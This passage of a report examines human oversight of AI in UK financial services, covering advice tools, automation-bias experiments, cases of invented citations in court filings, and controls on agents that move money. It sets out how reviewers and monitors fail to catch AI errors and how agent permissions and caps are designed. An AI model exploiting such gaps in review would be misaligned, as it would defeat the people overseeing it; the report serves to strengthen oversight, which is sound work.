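British firms have published less detail. Quilter (2026), one of the UK's largest advice networks, announced in March that all its advisers could use a tool called Aveni Assist to record, transcribe and summarise client meetings. The announcement describes the time the firm hopes to save, but mentions no review step and gives no measured results. The next phase will let AI "make recommendations, saving advisers even more time", according to Financial Planning Today's *Quilter rolls out AI tools to advisers*. Quilter's chief executive also expects AI to make checks of client files more effective. If the tool that recommends investments and the tool that checks the file use the same meeting summary, both will miss anything it leaves out.

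NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* reports that AI summaries have given the UK bank's private banking and wealth managers 30% more time for conversations with customers. Like the Morgan Stanley figures, this measures time. A firm that saves 30 minutes on a meeting could spend five of them confirming the facts with the client and still save 25.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank, has described a more thorough review, although for a different task. Its AI agent drafts reports on how clients acquired their wealth, which banks need to guard against money laundering. Bank of Singapore (2025) says the tool has cut the time to write a report from ten days to one hour. The client's relationship manager reviews and refines the draft before internal review teams assess it (The Straits Times, 2025). The tool also identifies gaps in the information and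 prompts staff to follow up, according to OCBC, the bank's parent company. An advice tool with the same feature could prompt the adviser to ask about withdrawals.

### Five human roles

Mills, an FCA executive director, spent the first half of 2026 studying how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His report classifies AI systems by how autonomous they are and names each level after the person's role.

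| Human role | Who does what | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An adviser has AI draft a suitability letter |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI work together | A customer and a chatbot build a budget |
| Consultant | The AI recommends, and the person guides and decides | AI compares products across the market, and an adviser signs off |
| Approver | The AI prepares an action, and the person authorises it | AI arranges a switch of savings account, and the customer authorises each step |
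| Observer | The AI acts within limits, and the person monitors the results | AI moves money and pays bills between providers |

Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach the last level. He expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls where an action is valuable or matters to the customer. Depending on the risk, a firm might choose prior approval, live supervision or review by exception, in which a person looks only at cases that the system flags or that fall outside set limits.

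This scale helps show who is responsible when AI acts, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. Summarising a client's facts and drafting her letter are both on the lowest level, where Mills thinks the UK's main rules on customer outcomes and managers' accountability work well. The pension mistake could happen at that level too, because an adviser who read the faulty summary and chose the fund herself would be an operator, and the client would lose just as much. Mills lists accuracy and overreliance among the risks at the lower levels, but a firm that set its reviews by autonomy alone would still check this work too lightly.

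The case for review by exception is stronger than it may appear, because a reviewer with 20 doubtful cases can ring clients and read transcripts instead of skimming 700 cases. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. Requiring reviewers to approve every case can overload them and encourage them to trust the model too much.

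However, review by exception depends on the system detecting the exceptions. In the pension case, every automatic check passed, and the model's input gave no grounds for low confidence, because the proposal suited the client described in the summary. A firm can reduce this risk by selecting some cases for review based on the client's circumstances rather than the model's confidence. It could send an adviser every case in which the client is over 55, is investing most of her savings, or has not answered the question about withdrawals.

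Judging whether a decision is reversible also takes some care. A client can usually switch pension funds within days and then switch back, but switching back won't recover any money she lost in between. Giving up a defined benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income for life, is usually permanent. UK law already requires people to take regulated advice before they transfer one worth more than £30,000, so these transfers would be a bad place to begin reviewing by exception.

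### A named adviser for every recommendation

The alternative is for a named adviser to approve each personal recommendation. The adviser has met the client and can ask questions that the form left out. She may notice that the client hesitated when they discussed losses, or that the client's husband answered for her.

A named adviser also gives the client someone to question. If staff review only the recommendations that the system flags, nobody at the firm will have judged whether the advice fits for most clients. The firm and its senior managers would still be responsible, but if a client complained, they could show only that the system had raised no warning.

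An adviser's approval does little to check the advice if she sees only the letter. Mills argues that keeping a person in the loop "will not be enough". Firms also need to decide what she is expected to do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, and how the firm records her objections and passes them on. For a pension recommendation, the adviser would need the confirmed facts, the transcript, the proposed investments, at least one alternative, and enough time to reject the proposal.

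The main objection is cost. If a proper approval takes half an hour and the adviser's time costs £150 an hour, each approval costs £75. That is about 0.02% of the pension for the client with £400,000. For someone with £5,000 to invest, it is 1.5%, more than twice the annual charge on the fictional Larkfield fund. Firms that have to pay the same amount for each approval, whatever the client's wealth, will prefer wealthy clients.

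Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Around 26% of people trust general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, although few realise they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice went wrong. So for many people, the realistic alternative to AI advice from a regulated firm is a chatbot from an unregulated firm, or no help.

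Suppose 1,000 people with modest savings use an AI service that no adviser reviews, and it leaves 980 of them £300 better off and 20 of them £2,000 worse off. The gains total £294,000 and the losses £40,000. If an adviser approved each recommendation for £75 and caught 70% of the mistakes, the reviews would cost £75,000 and prevent only £28,000 of losses. The service might then have to charge so much that few of the 1,000 would use it.

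If mistakes were equally common with larger sums but cost £10,000 each, the same reviews would prevent £140,000 of losses at a cost of £75,000. On these figures, individual approval makes sense for people with large pensions but not for those with small savings.

The 20 people who lost money might not accept this reasoning. A firm that gives personal advice owes each client a suitable recommendation, so it can't defend bad advice to one client by pointing to what the others gained. Targeted support partly avoids this problem, because the firm recommends something to a group and doesn't claim to have considered everything about each member. A qualified person can approve the group's definition and the suggestion once, and then other staff can check a sample of the results.

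Even then, the firm has to put people in the right group. If nobody had recorded the plans of the client with the mortgage, software would wrongly group her with people who won't touch their pensions for ten years. Asking her a short question about withdrawals would take almost no effort and would protect her whether or not an adviser saw her case.

A firm could therefore confirm the key facts with every client but require an adviser's approval only for personal recommendations, especially those that involve large sums or are hard to reverse. For small, routine changes, such as moving spare cash into a better savings account, it could review only the exceptions. Many people who don't have an adviser now would still not have one under this arrangement.

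The boundary between these services may move. Mills recommended that the FCA examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects that work within three to six months of his July report. Mills also suggested that the FCA might later let firms use AI to give more individual help, if models become more capable and make fewer mistakes.

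### Lending, insurance claims and audit

Other regulated decisions differ from advice in whom a mistake hurts and whether that person finds out.

| Decision | Who reviews, and when | Can the affected person contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan | Software decides many cases, and an underwriter takes borderline ones before the decision | Usually yes, through human intervention if the decision was solely automated, or a complaint |
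| Insurance claim | Software can pay simple claims, and a claims handler decides complex or doubtful ones | Yes, through a complaint and, for UK consumers, the Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Company audit | An auditor reviews during the audit and takes responsibility before signing | The company can dispute findings, but investors have no similar right over how auditors choose their tests |

In lending, AI often replaces an older formula. Mills points out that the human role hardly changes when a lender adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automated. He expects people to stay more involved in unusual business loans, where underwriters would guide the AI on difficult cases.

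Lenders also get one-sided feedback, because they learn which approved borrowers fail to repay but never whether the people they refused would have repaid. If underwriters see only borderline cases, a model could go on wrongly giving some sound applicants very low scores for years. The lender should have underwriters read a sample of clear refusals too. An applicant's right to contest a refusal helps only if she suspects that it was wrong. In the US, a lender must give her specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

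In insurance, an overpayment costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may leave a customer unable to repair her home. Insurers therefore have good reason to let software pay small, straightforward claims and have a person approve every refusal. An insurer that reviewed payments and automated refusals would protect its own money but leave customers exposed to wrong refusals. Slow reviews can also harm customers, and UK insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly and may not reject them unreasonably.

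A claimant usually knows what happened to her home and how much the insurer paid, so she can often recognise a bad decision. But a pension client who receives a confidently worded letter may not realise that anything is wrong until she tries to withdraw her money. Her right to complain protects her only after the loss, which is a further reason to involve her before the firm makes its recommendation.

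Audit comes closest to the pension case, because auditors also use AI to summarise long records that might contain one important remark. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives a hypothetical example in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), in which an audit firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes and point out possible risks. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages. It then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them, and combines the results. Its instructions are to cite a passage for everything it includes, and to include a matter when its relevance is unclear.

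Even with this design, the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes herself. Citations help her check what the summary contains, but they don't show her what it leaves out. The firm considered a more complex system that might have made this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could reach the required quality every time. The tool still helps her concentrate on the right passages and may find a connection she would have missed.

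The FRC's other example allows much less human review. A tool reads a company's sales contracts, looks for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, and gives each contract a risk score. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks every score, but the tool refers uncertain cases to a person, and the auditor considers whether the overall result fits what she knows about the company.

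The difference is reasonable because the contract tool only affects which contracts auditors test. They test the selected contracts themselves and may use other procedures to check the same revenue. The firm also tests the tool beforehand on varied contracts, including deliberately ambiguous ones. A risky contract with a low score could still go untested, so the guidance tells auditors to watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly. A firm could go further and test a few randomly chosen low-scoring contracts.

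In both examples the auditor remains responsible for the result. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, confirms that using AI does not change who is accountable for audit quality. The guidance also advises firms to place reviews early in a process, because errors can multiply as one part of a system passes its results to the next. For the wealth manager, that means checking the meeting summary before it reaches the client's file.

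## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Giving reviewers the right documents at the right step doesn't guarantee that they will notice errors. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors, miss many others, and sometimes change answers that were already right. Most of these experiments tested doctors and paid volunteers, and a few tested bankers.

### People and AI, together and apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before many firms used language models. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores (the standard deviation). This puts results from different kinds of test on one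 scale.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.23.

The second figure averages two opposite results, so it doesn't prove that human review makes AI worse. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%.

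The hotel result shows that reviewers can catch errors and still make the results less accurate overall. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI would judge 73 correctly and 27 wrongly. If people corrected eight of the 27 errors, or about 30%, but overturned 12 of the correct answers, the number of correct answers would fall to 69. A firm therefore needs to know how many correct answers its reviewers overturn as well as how many errors they catch.

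The average is a poor guide to reviewing client letters. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options, and in most of these the person and the AI each made the whole decision. An adviser checking a letter may have information the model was never given, such as a remark the client made on the phone. She may be more like the people identifying birds when the question is about the client's needs. The software is probably better at checking whether a fund's past returns add up, so she should leave that calculation to it.

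### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Some researchers give reviewers AI advice with deliberate mistakes and count how many of the mistakes the reviewers follow. Much of this work comes from medicine, where experts can usually agree on the right answer.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

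| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, in 30% of the later cases. Reviewers of a better system would see fewer errors, and the baggage-search experiments suggest this might make each one harder to catch.

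*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

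Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where scores would have been about 28 points lower. These doctors had over 12 minutes per case and recent training in the weaknesses of AI. Every group in the trial had AI, so the trial can't show whether these doctors would have done better without it.

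*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing some participants image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

### Experiments in lending and investment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run one of the few large experiments with people who work in banks. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay.

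A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI, they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI, they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

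Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these professional reviewers chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The reviewers rejected much of the useful advice but still absorbed some of the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Only a few euros were at stake and reviewers saw only six facts about each applicant, so lenders with full files might do better.

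The FCA's nearest equivalent tested consumers rather than professional reviewers. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge whether an algorithm had made the right lending decision in five invented cases. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation. A description of all the data available to the algorithm helped people notice flaws in its logic, such as ignoring a relevant fact, but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. People who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but made worse judgments on average.

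Two experiments in real financial firms had better results. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Such encouragement is cheap, but its effect may wear off.

The other comes closest to the wealth manager's work. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank whose customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, especially on riskier investments, and were better off as a result. They followed it because a person's involvement made it more appealing, not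 because they thought a banker and an AI would give better advice together. If the advice had been bad, the same effect could have cost them money.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises research finding that people defer to a machine more when its answer is hard to check. An adviser can check a fund's charge against the fact sheet in seconds. Checking that a meeting summary leaves nothing out takes far longer, so she is likely to check the charge but trust the summary.

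Advisers also see less reason to check after a run of good drafts, especially when they are tired or rushed. But the doctors in Pakistan were not rushed, so time pressure can't be the only cause.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see how an algorithm reached a decision, they may check whether it followed its own rule instead of whether the rule was any good. Extra information also makes mistakes easier to overlook. An adviser reviewing a letter that gives three good reasons for choosing a fund may check the reasons and forget to ask what the client needs the money for. In an experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes, participants didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

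Reviewers may also lose the skill they need over the years. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Even so, trainee advisers who have never written a recommendation will have trouble recognising a bad one.

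Some reviewers notice a problem and let it pass. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Claims, citations and a government report

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the US health insurer Cigna refused some claims. Software checked the diagnosis and treatment on each claim against Cigna's list of accepted pairs and set aside the claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on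 each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still receive a bill. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours of doctors' time, while at one minute each they would take 5,000 hours. In 1.2 seconds, no doctor could have judged whether an unusual patient needed an unusual test, however good the software was.

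In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases involving invented legal citations, in a judgment known as *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister helping a homeless man challenge Haringey council cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers discovered this when they couldn't find them. The law centre that had instructed the barrister at first described the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". It later said that it did not normally check a barrister's citations and had not imagined that any might be invented. The barrister denied using AI to write the document, but the court did not accept her account and concluded that she had either deliberately included false citations or used generative AI.

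In the second case, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, the client used AI for legal research and his solicitor relied on that research. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators and warned that guidance alone was not enough to prevent such misuse.

At least one qualified lawyer handled each set of documents before it reached the court. The law centre trusted the barrister, and the solicitor trusted his client. Anyone could have discovered that the cases were invented by searching a free public database, which takes about a minute per case.

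Deloitte's Australian firm made a similar mistake in a report for the country's employment department, which paid about A$440,000 for it. The report, published in July 2025, examined a computer system used to penalise jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that didn't exist. The report also included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o.

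Deloitte acknowledged that some references and footnotes were wrong. The firm and the department said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Deloitte did not say at the time whether AI had caused the errors or how its staff had checked the references. The findings may well be sound, but readers rely on references to check them.

Outsiders found the problem in all three cases: journalists, the opposing lawyers and an academic. But outsiders don't usually read the investment letters that clients receive.

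### Can a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He objected first that people can't do what the policies expect of them, as experiments on automation bias show. He also objected that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency that would never let an unreliable system decide alone can adopt it once a person has to sign each decision. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who signed.

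Green instead wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the justification and reject it. Walter (2023) made a related proposal for the EU's AI Act while lawmakers were still drafting it. He wanted human oversight to be tested, and argued that nobody should rely on it where the tests showed that it failed to prevent harm or made harm worse.

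Green wrote about governments, but his argument also fits a firm that lets AI choose investments. Suppose the wealth manager's tests show that its assistant proposes an unsuitable fund in one case out of ten. The firm would not let the assistant advise clients directly. But it might still launch the tool because advisers approve every proposal, without measuring how many unsuitable ones they catch. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that clients may also follow a bad proposal more readily once an adviser has endorsed it.

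Some financial regulators now hold a similar view. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 article in Risk.net, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI. In June 2026, the FSB, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, published a consultation that lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken supervision of AI.

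Several participants made the same point at roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025. They wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Firms have a financial interest in this position because reviewers are expensive, but that doesn't make it wrong.

The best reply to Green is that poor review may still be better than none. In Vaccaro and colleagues' summary, the AI did better alone in some settings and worse in others, and a firm often can't tell in advance which applies to a particular client. The Parliament Magazine also mentions cases in which oversight worked, such as child welfare staff in the UK correcting an algorithm's mistaken advice. Even an adviser who catches only half of the unsuitable proposals protects the clients in that half, provided she doesn't spoil too many good ones.

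An adviser can also listen to a client's objection and make an exception, and testing the whole process is no substitute for that. Monitoring might show that 99% of clients received suitable advice without revealing that one client has a mortgage to repay. Responsibility for a process can also become a formality, just as approving a letter can, if a senior manager signs a quarterly report on an AI system she doesn't understand.

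Regulators still want people to oversee AI. The same FSB document suggests that a firm's board might prohibit fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. The FSB's final guidance in October called for clear, risk-based triggers that require AI agents to seek human approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) describes the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for the EU's banks, meeting national regulators to make sure bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks.

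Green's argument is most convincing against review that nobody has measured. It is a good reason for a firm to test its reviewers and to refuse to launch a system that is safe only if those reviewers are nearly perfect. It is a much weaker reason to stop human review, because evidence that people miss errors doesn't show that the firm's other controls would catch them.

### What helps reviewers do better

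Training alone is not a reliable remedy, since the doctors who followed mistakes deliberately planted in ChatGPT's answers had just completed a 20-hour course. There is more evidence that changing how people review helps.

One way to help reviewers catch errors is to have them make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion, such as a delay before it appeared. Taken together, the methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. People least liked the designs that helped them most, so a firm might expect complaints.

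Independent judgment also preserves what people and AI models each know. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models made different errors. The people made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. If they had seen the answers first, some would probably have repeated the models' mistakes.

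Straight after the meeting, an adviser can write down the three or four facts that any recommendation must respect. For the pension client, the list would include "£60,000 in 18 months". She can then check the AI assistant's draft against her list in a couple of minutes, without relying on the AI's summary. If she wrote every letter herself before reading the draft, the assistant would save her no work.

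Warnings about particular answers can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 doctors on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on three other language models' ratings of its accuracy. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't see this information, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

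That result is promising, but the conditions favoured the traffic light. The researchers had planted the errors. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than those a language model makes naturally, because they might make the same mistakes themselves. A green light on a faulty letter could also make an adviser less careful than no light at all. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

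Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage, then telling the screener whether she spotted them. A firm could put known errors into a small share of the drafts that advisers review and tell each adviser straight afterwards whether they caught them. If 1% of drafts contain a real error and the firm plants errors in another 4%, an adviser will see an error in about one draft in 20 instead of one in 100. The software must stop every planted error from reaching a client, even if the adviser approves it. The firm should tell advisers that it plants errors, since secret tests could destroy their trust.

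The case for workload limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. A Cigna doctor could not have considered a claim properly in 1.2 seconds, so some minimum review time is necessary. But the doctors in Pakistan missed errors even with ample time. A firm could estimate how long a proper review takes by timing experienced advisers who know that a draft contains an error, and then limit each adviser's daily queue accordingly. Software that only blocks the "approve" button for five minutes would not ensure that the adviser spends that time reviewing the draft.

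A second reviewer helps when the two reviewers work separately. If the second adviser sees that a colleague has already approved a letter, she may read it less carefully, as the law centre did with its barrister's citations. To prevent this, the firm can hide the first decision from her, or have one person check the letter against the fund documents and the other check it against the meeting transcript. Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review, so it makes most sense for large or irreversible decisions.

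Linking each sentence to its source should make reviewers defer less to the AI, because people rely on AI more when checking is difficult. None of the trials above tested such links directly. Such links would have helped in *Ayinde*, where a link to a case that didn't exist would have led nowhere. They don't help reviewers notice omissions. Consumers in the FCA's study became worse at noticing wrong data when they had more data to look at, so a display that opens the relevant paragraph is likely to work better than one that lists every document in the client's file.

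### What a low override rate can't show

Many firms can easily count how often reviewers change or reject what the AI proposes. Suppose the wealth manager's advisers override 2% of their assistant's investment proposals. Three very different situations could produce that figure:

| Out of 1,000 proposals | Unsuitable proposals | Unsuitable ones caught | Sound ones overturned | Override rate | Unsuitable ones approved |
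|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive advisers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| Poor model, inattentive advisers | 200 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 182 |
| Good model, arbitrary overrides | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 20 |

The override rate depends on three unknowns. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, d is the share of wrong proposals that advisers catch, and f is the share of sound proposals that they overturn, then

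override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

A single figure can't determine all three. Setting advisers a target, such as overriding at least 5% of proposals, would make matters worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to overturn sound ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study rejected the AI's choice very often, but the discriminatory AI still influenced them.

A firm can estimate d by planting errors. Suppose it plants 100 over several months and advisers catch 60. Their recall is then about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 70%. If they also caught 90 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 150 real errors in total, and about 60 of them reached clients. Given the range for recall, the number that reached clients could be from about 40 to 90.

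Planting errors is a reliable test only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Staff can easily plant a wrong date, but an omission, such as a missing conversation about a mortgage, is much harder to plant. If the firm plants mostly wrong dates, it will overestimate how many real errors its advisers catch. It can build better tests by looking at omissions it has already confirmed and removing the same kinds of fact from other summaries.

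To estimate f, the firm can give an experienced adviser a random sample of overridden proposals, mixed with some that her colleagues approved, without telling her which are which. She also needs the meeting transcripts. If she judges most of the overridden proposals sound, her colleagues are rejecting good advice.

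## How does oversight change when the AI can act?

When an adviser rejects an AI assistant's unsuitable proposal or corrects its letter before sending it, the mistake doesn't harm the client. If the assistant can place the order or send the letter itself, an error takes effect as soon as it acts, and more may follow within seconds. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu of the FCA attributed the new risks of agents mainly to "the ability for something to be done at pace".

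The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's digital regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is its freedom to choose the steps. An agent that can only read files can't sell anything, even if it plans its own research, but one that follows a fixed script can still lose a client's money if the script ends in a payment.

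Surveys tend to blur the difference between agents that choose their own steps and agents that can take consequential actions. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Yet in the UK regulators' survey, only 2% of firms had agents that start and carry out actions with little live human involvement. Both findings could be right if many "autonomous" agents choose which documents to read but can't move money.

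### A transfer in five steps

Suppose the wealth manager lets an agent handle withdrawals. A client emails, "Please send £30,000 from my investment account to my bank." She has an ordinary investment account with the firm and also an ISA, a UK account that shelters investments from tax. She means the ordinary one.

| Step | What the agent does | What the log records | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
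| 1. Read the request | Identifies the client, the amount and the account | The email and the account the agent chose | None |
| 2. Check the details | Looks up her balance, her stored bank details and any fraud warnings | Each record the agent opened, and its contents | None, because nothing changes |
| 3. Sell investments | Sells £30,000 of a fund | The approved plan, the order, the price and the time | A person approves the whole plan, including the payment |
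| 4. Pay the money | Sends £30,000 to her stored bank account | The instruction and the bank's confirmation | Step 3's approval applies unless a detail has changed |
| 5. Update and confirm | Amends her file and emails her | The old and new entries, and the email | None, if the email uses fixed wording |

This log is a trace that covers actions as well as text. It needs to record the values before and after each change so that staff can reverse any that are wrong.

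The approval comes before the sale because buying the fund back later may cost more. Software should tie the approval to the exact account, amount and destination, and cancel it if any of them changes. If the email had asked the firm to use a new bank account, someone would have needed to phone the client on the number already in her file, because fraudsters often send such requests.

Suppose the agent picks the ISA at step 1. It carries out every later step correctly, but on the wrong account, and emails the client to confirm that the firm has paid £30,000 to her bank. The email is true, so a reviewer who reads only the email will find nothing wrong. But £30,000 of her savings has lost its tax protection, and she generally can't put it all back at once, because people may pay no more than £20,000 a year into ISAs.

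### How errors build up

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all n steps right is rⁿ. With 99% reliability per step:

- over five steps, 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%
- over twenty steps, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, or about 82%

If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 49 in every 1,000 five-step transfers would contain an error, as would about 182 in every 1,000 twenty-step tasks. To complete 99% of twenty-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

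Errors in real tasks are rarely independent. If they cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks go wrong, but each failed task contains more errors. In the extreme case, where a task is either right at every step or wrong at every step, 99% accuracy per step would mean that 99% of twenty-step tasks finish correctly. A firm therefore can't work out the reliability of a whole task from tests of single steps, and has to run complete tasks and check the results.

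Checks between steps can stop an early mistake from spreading. If software catches 80% of errors as they happen, and the agent or a person corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%. About 96% of twenty-step tasks would then finish without an error, up from 82%.

### Limiting what the agent can do

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and no more authority than the person it acts for. The withdrawal agent needs to read the client's file, sell her holdings and pay the bank account on record. It doesn't need a tool for changing bank details. Removing the tool is safer than telling the model not to use it, because the model may not follow the instruction.

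Limits on spending and volume reduce the damage when other controls fail. If a fault made the agent send a wrong payment of £5,000 every ten seconds, it would send £1.8 million in an hour. A limit of £100,000 an hour would stop it after 20 payments, in a little over three minutes.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. It also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, which works with reference codes instead. A cap on the total would stop a runaway series of payments, but not a single withdrawal of £30,000 from the wrong account.

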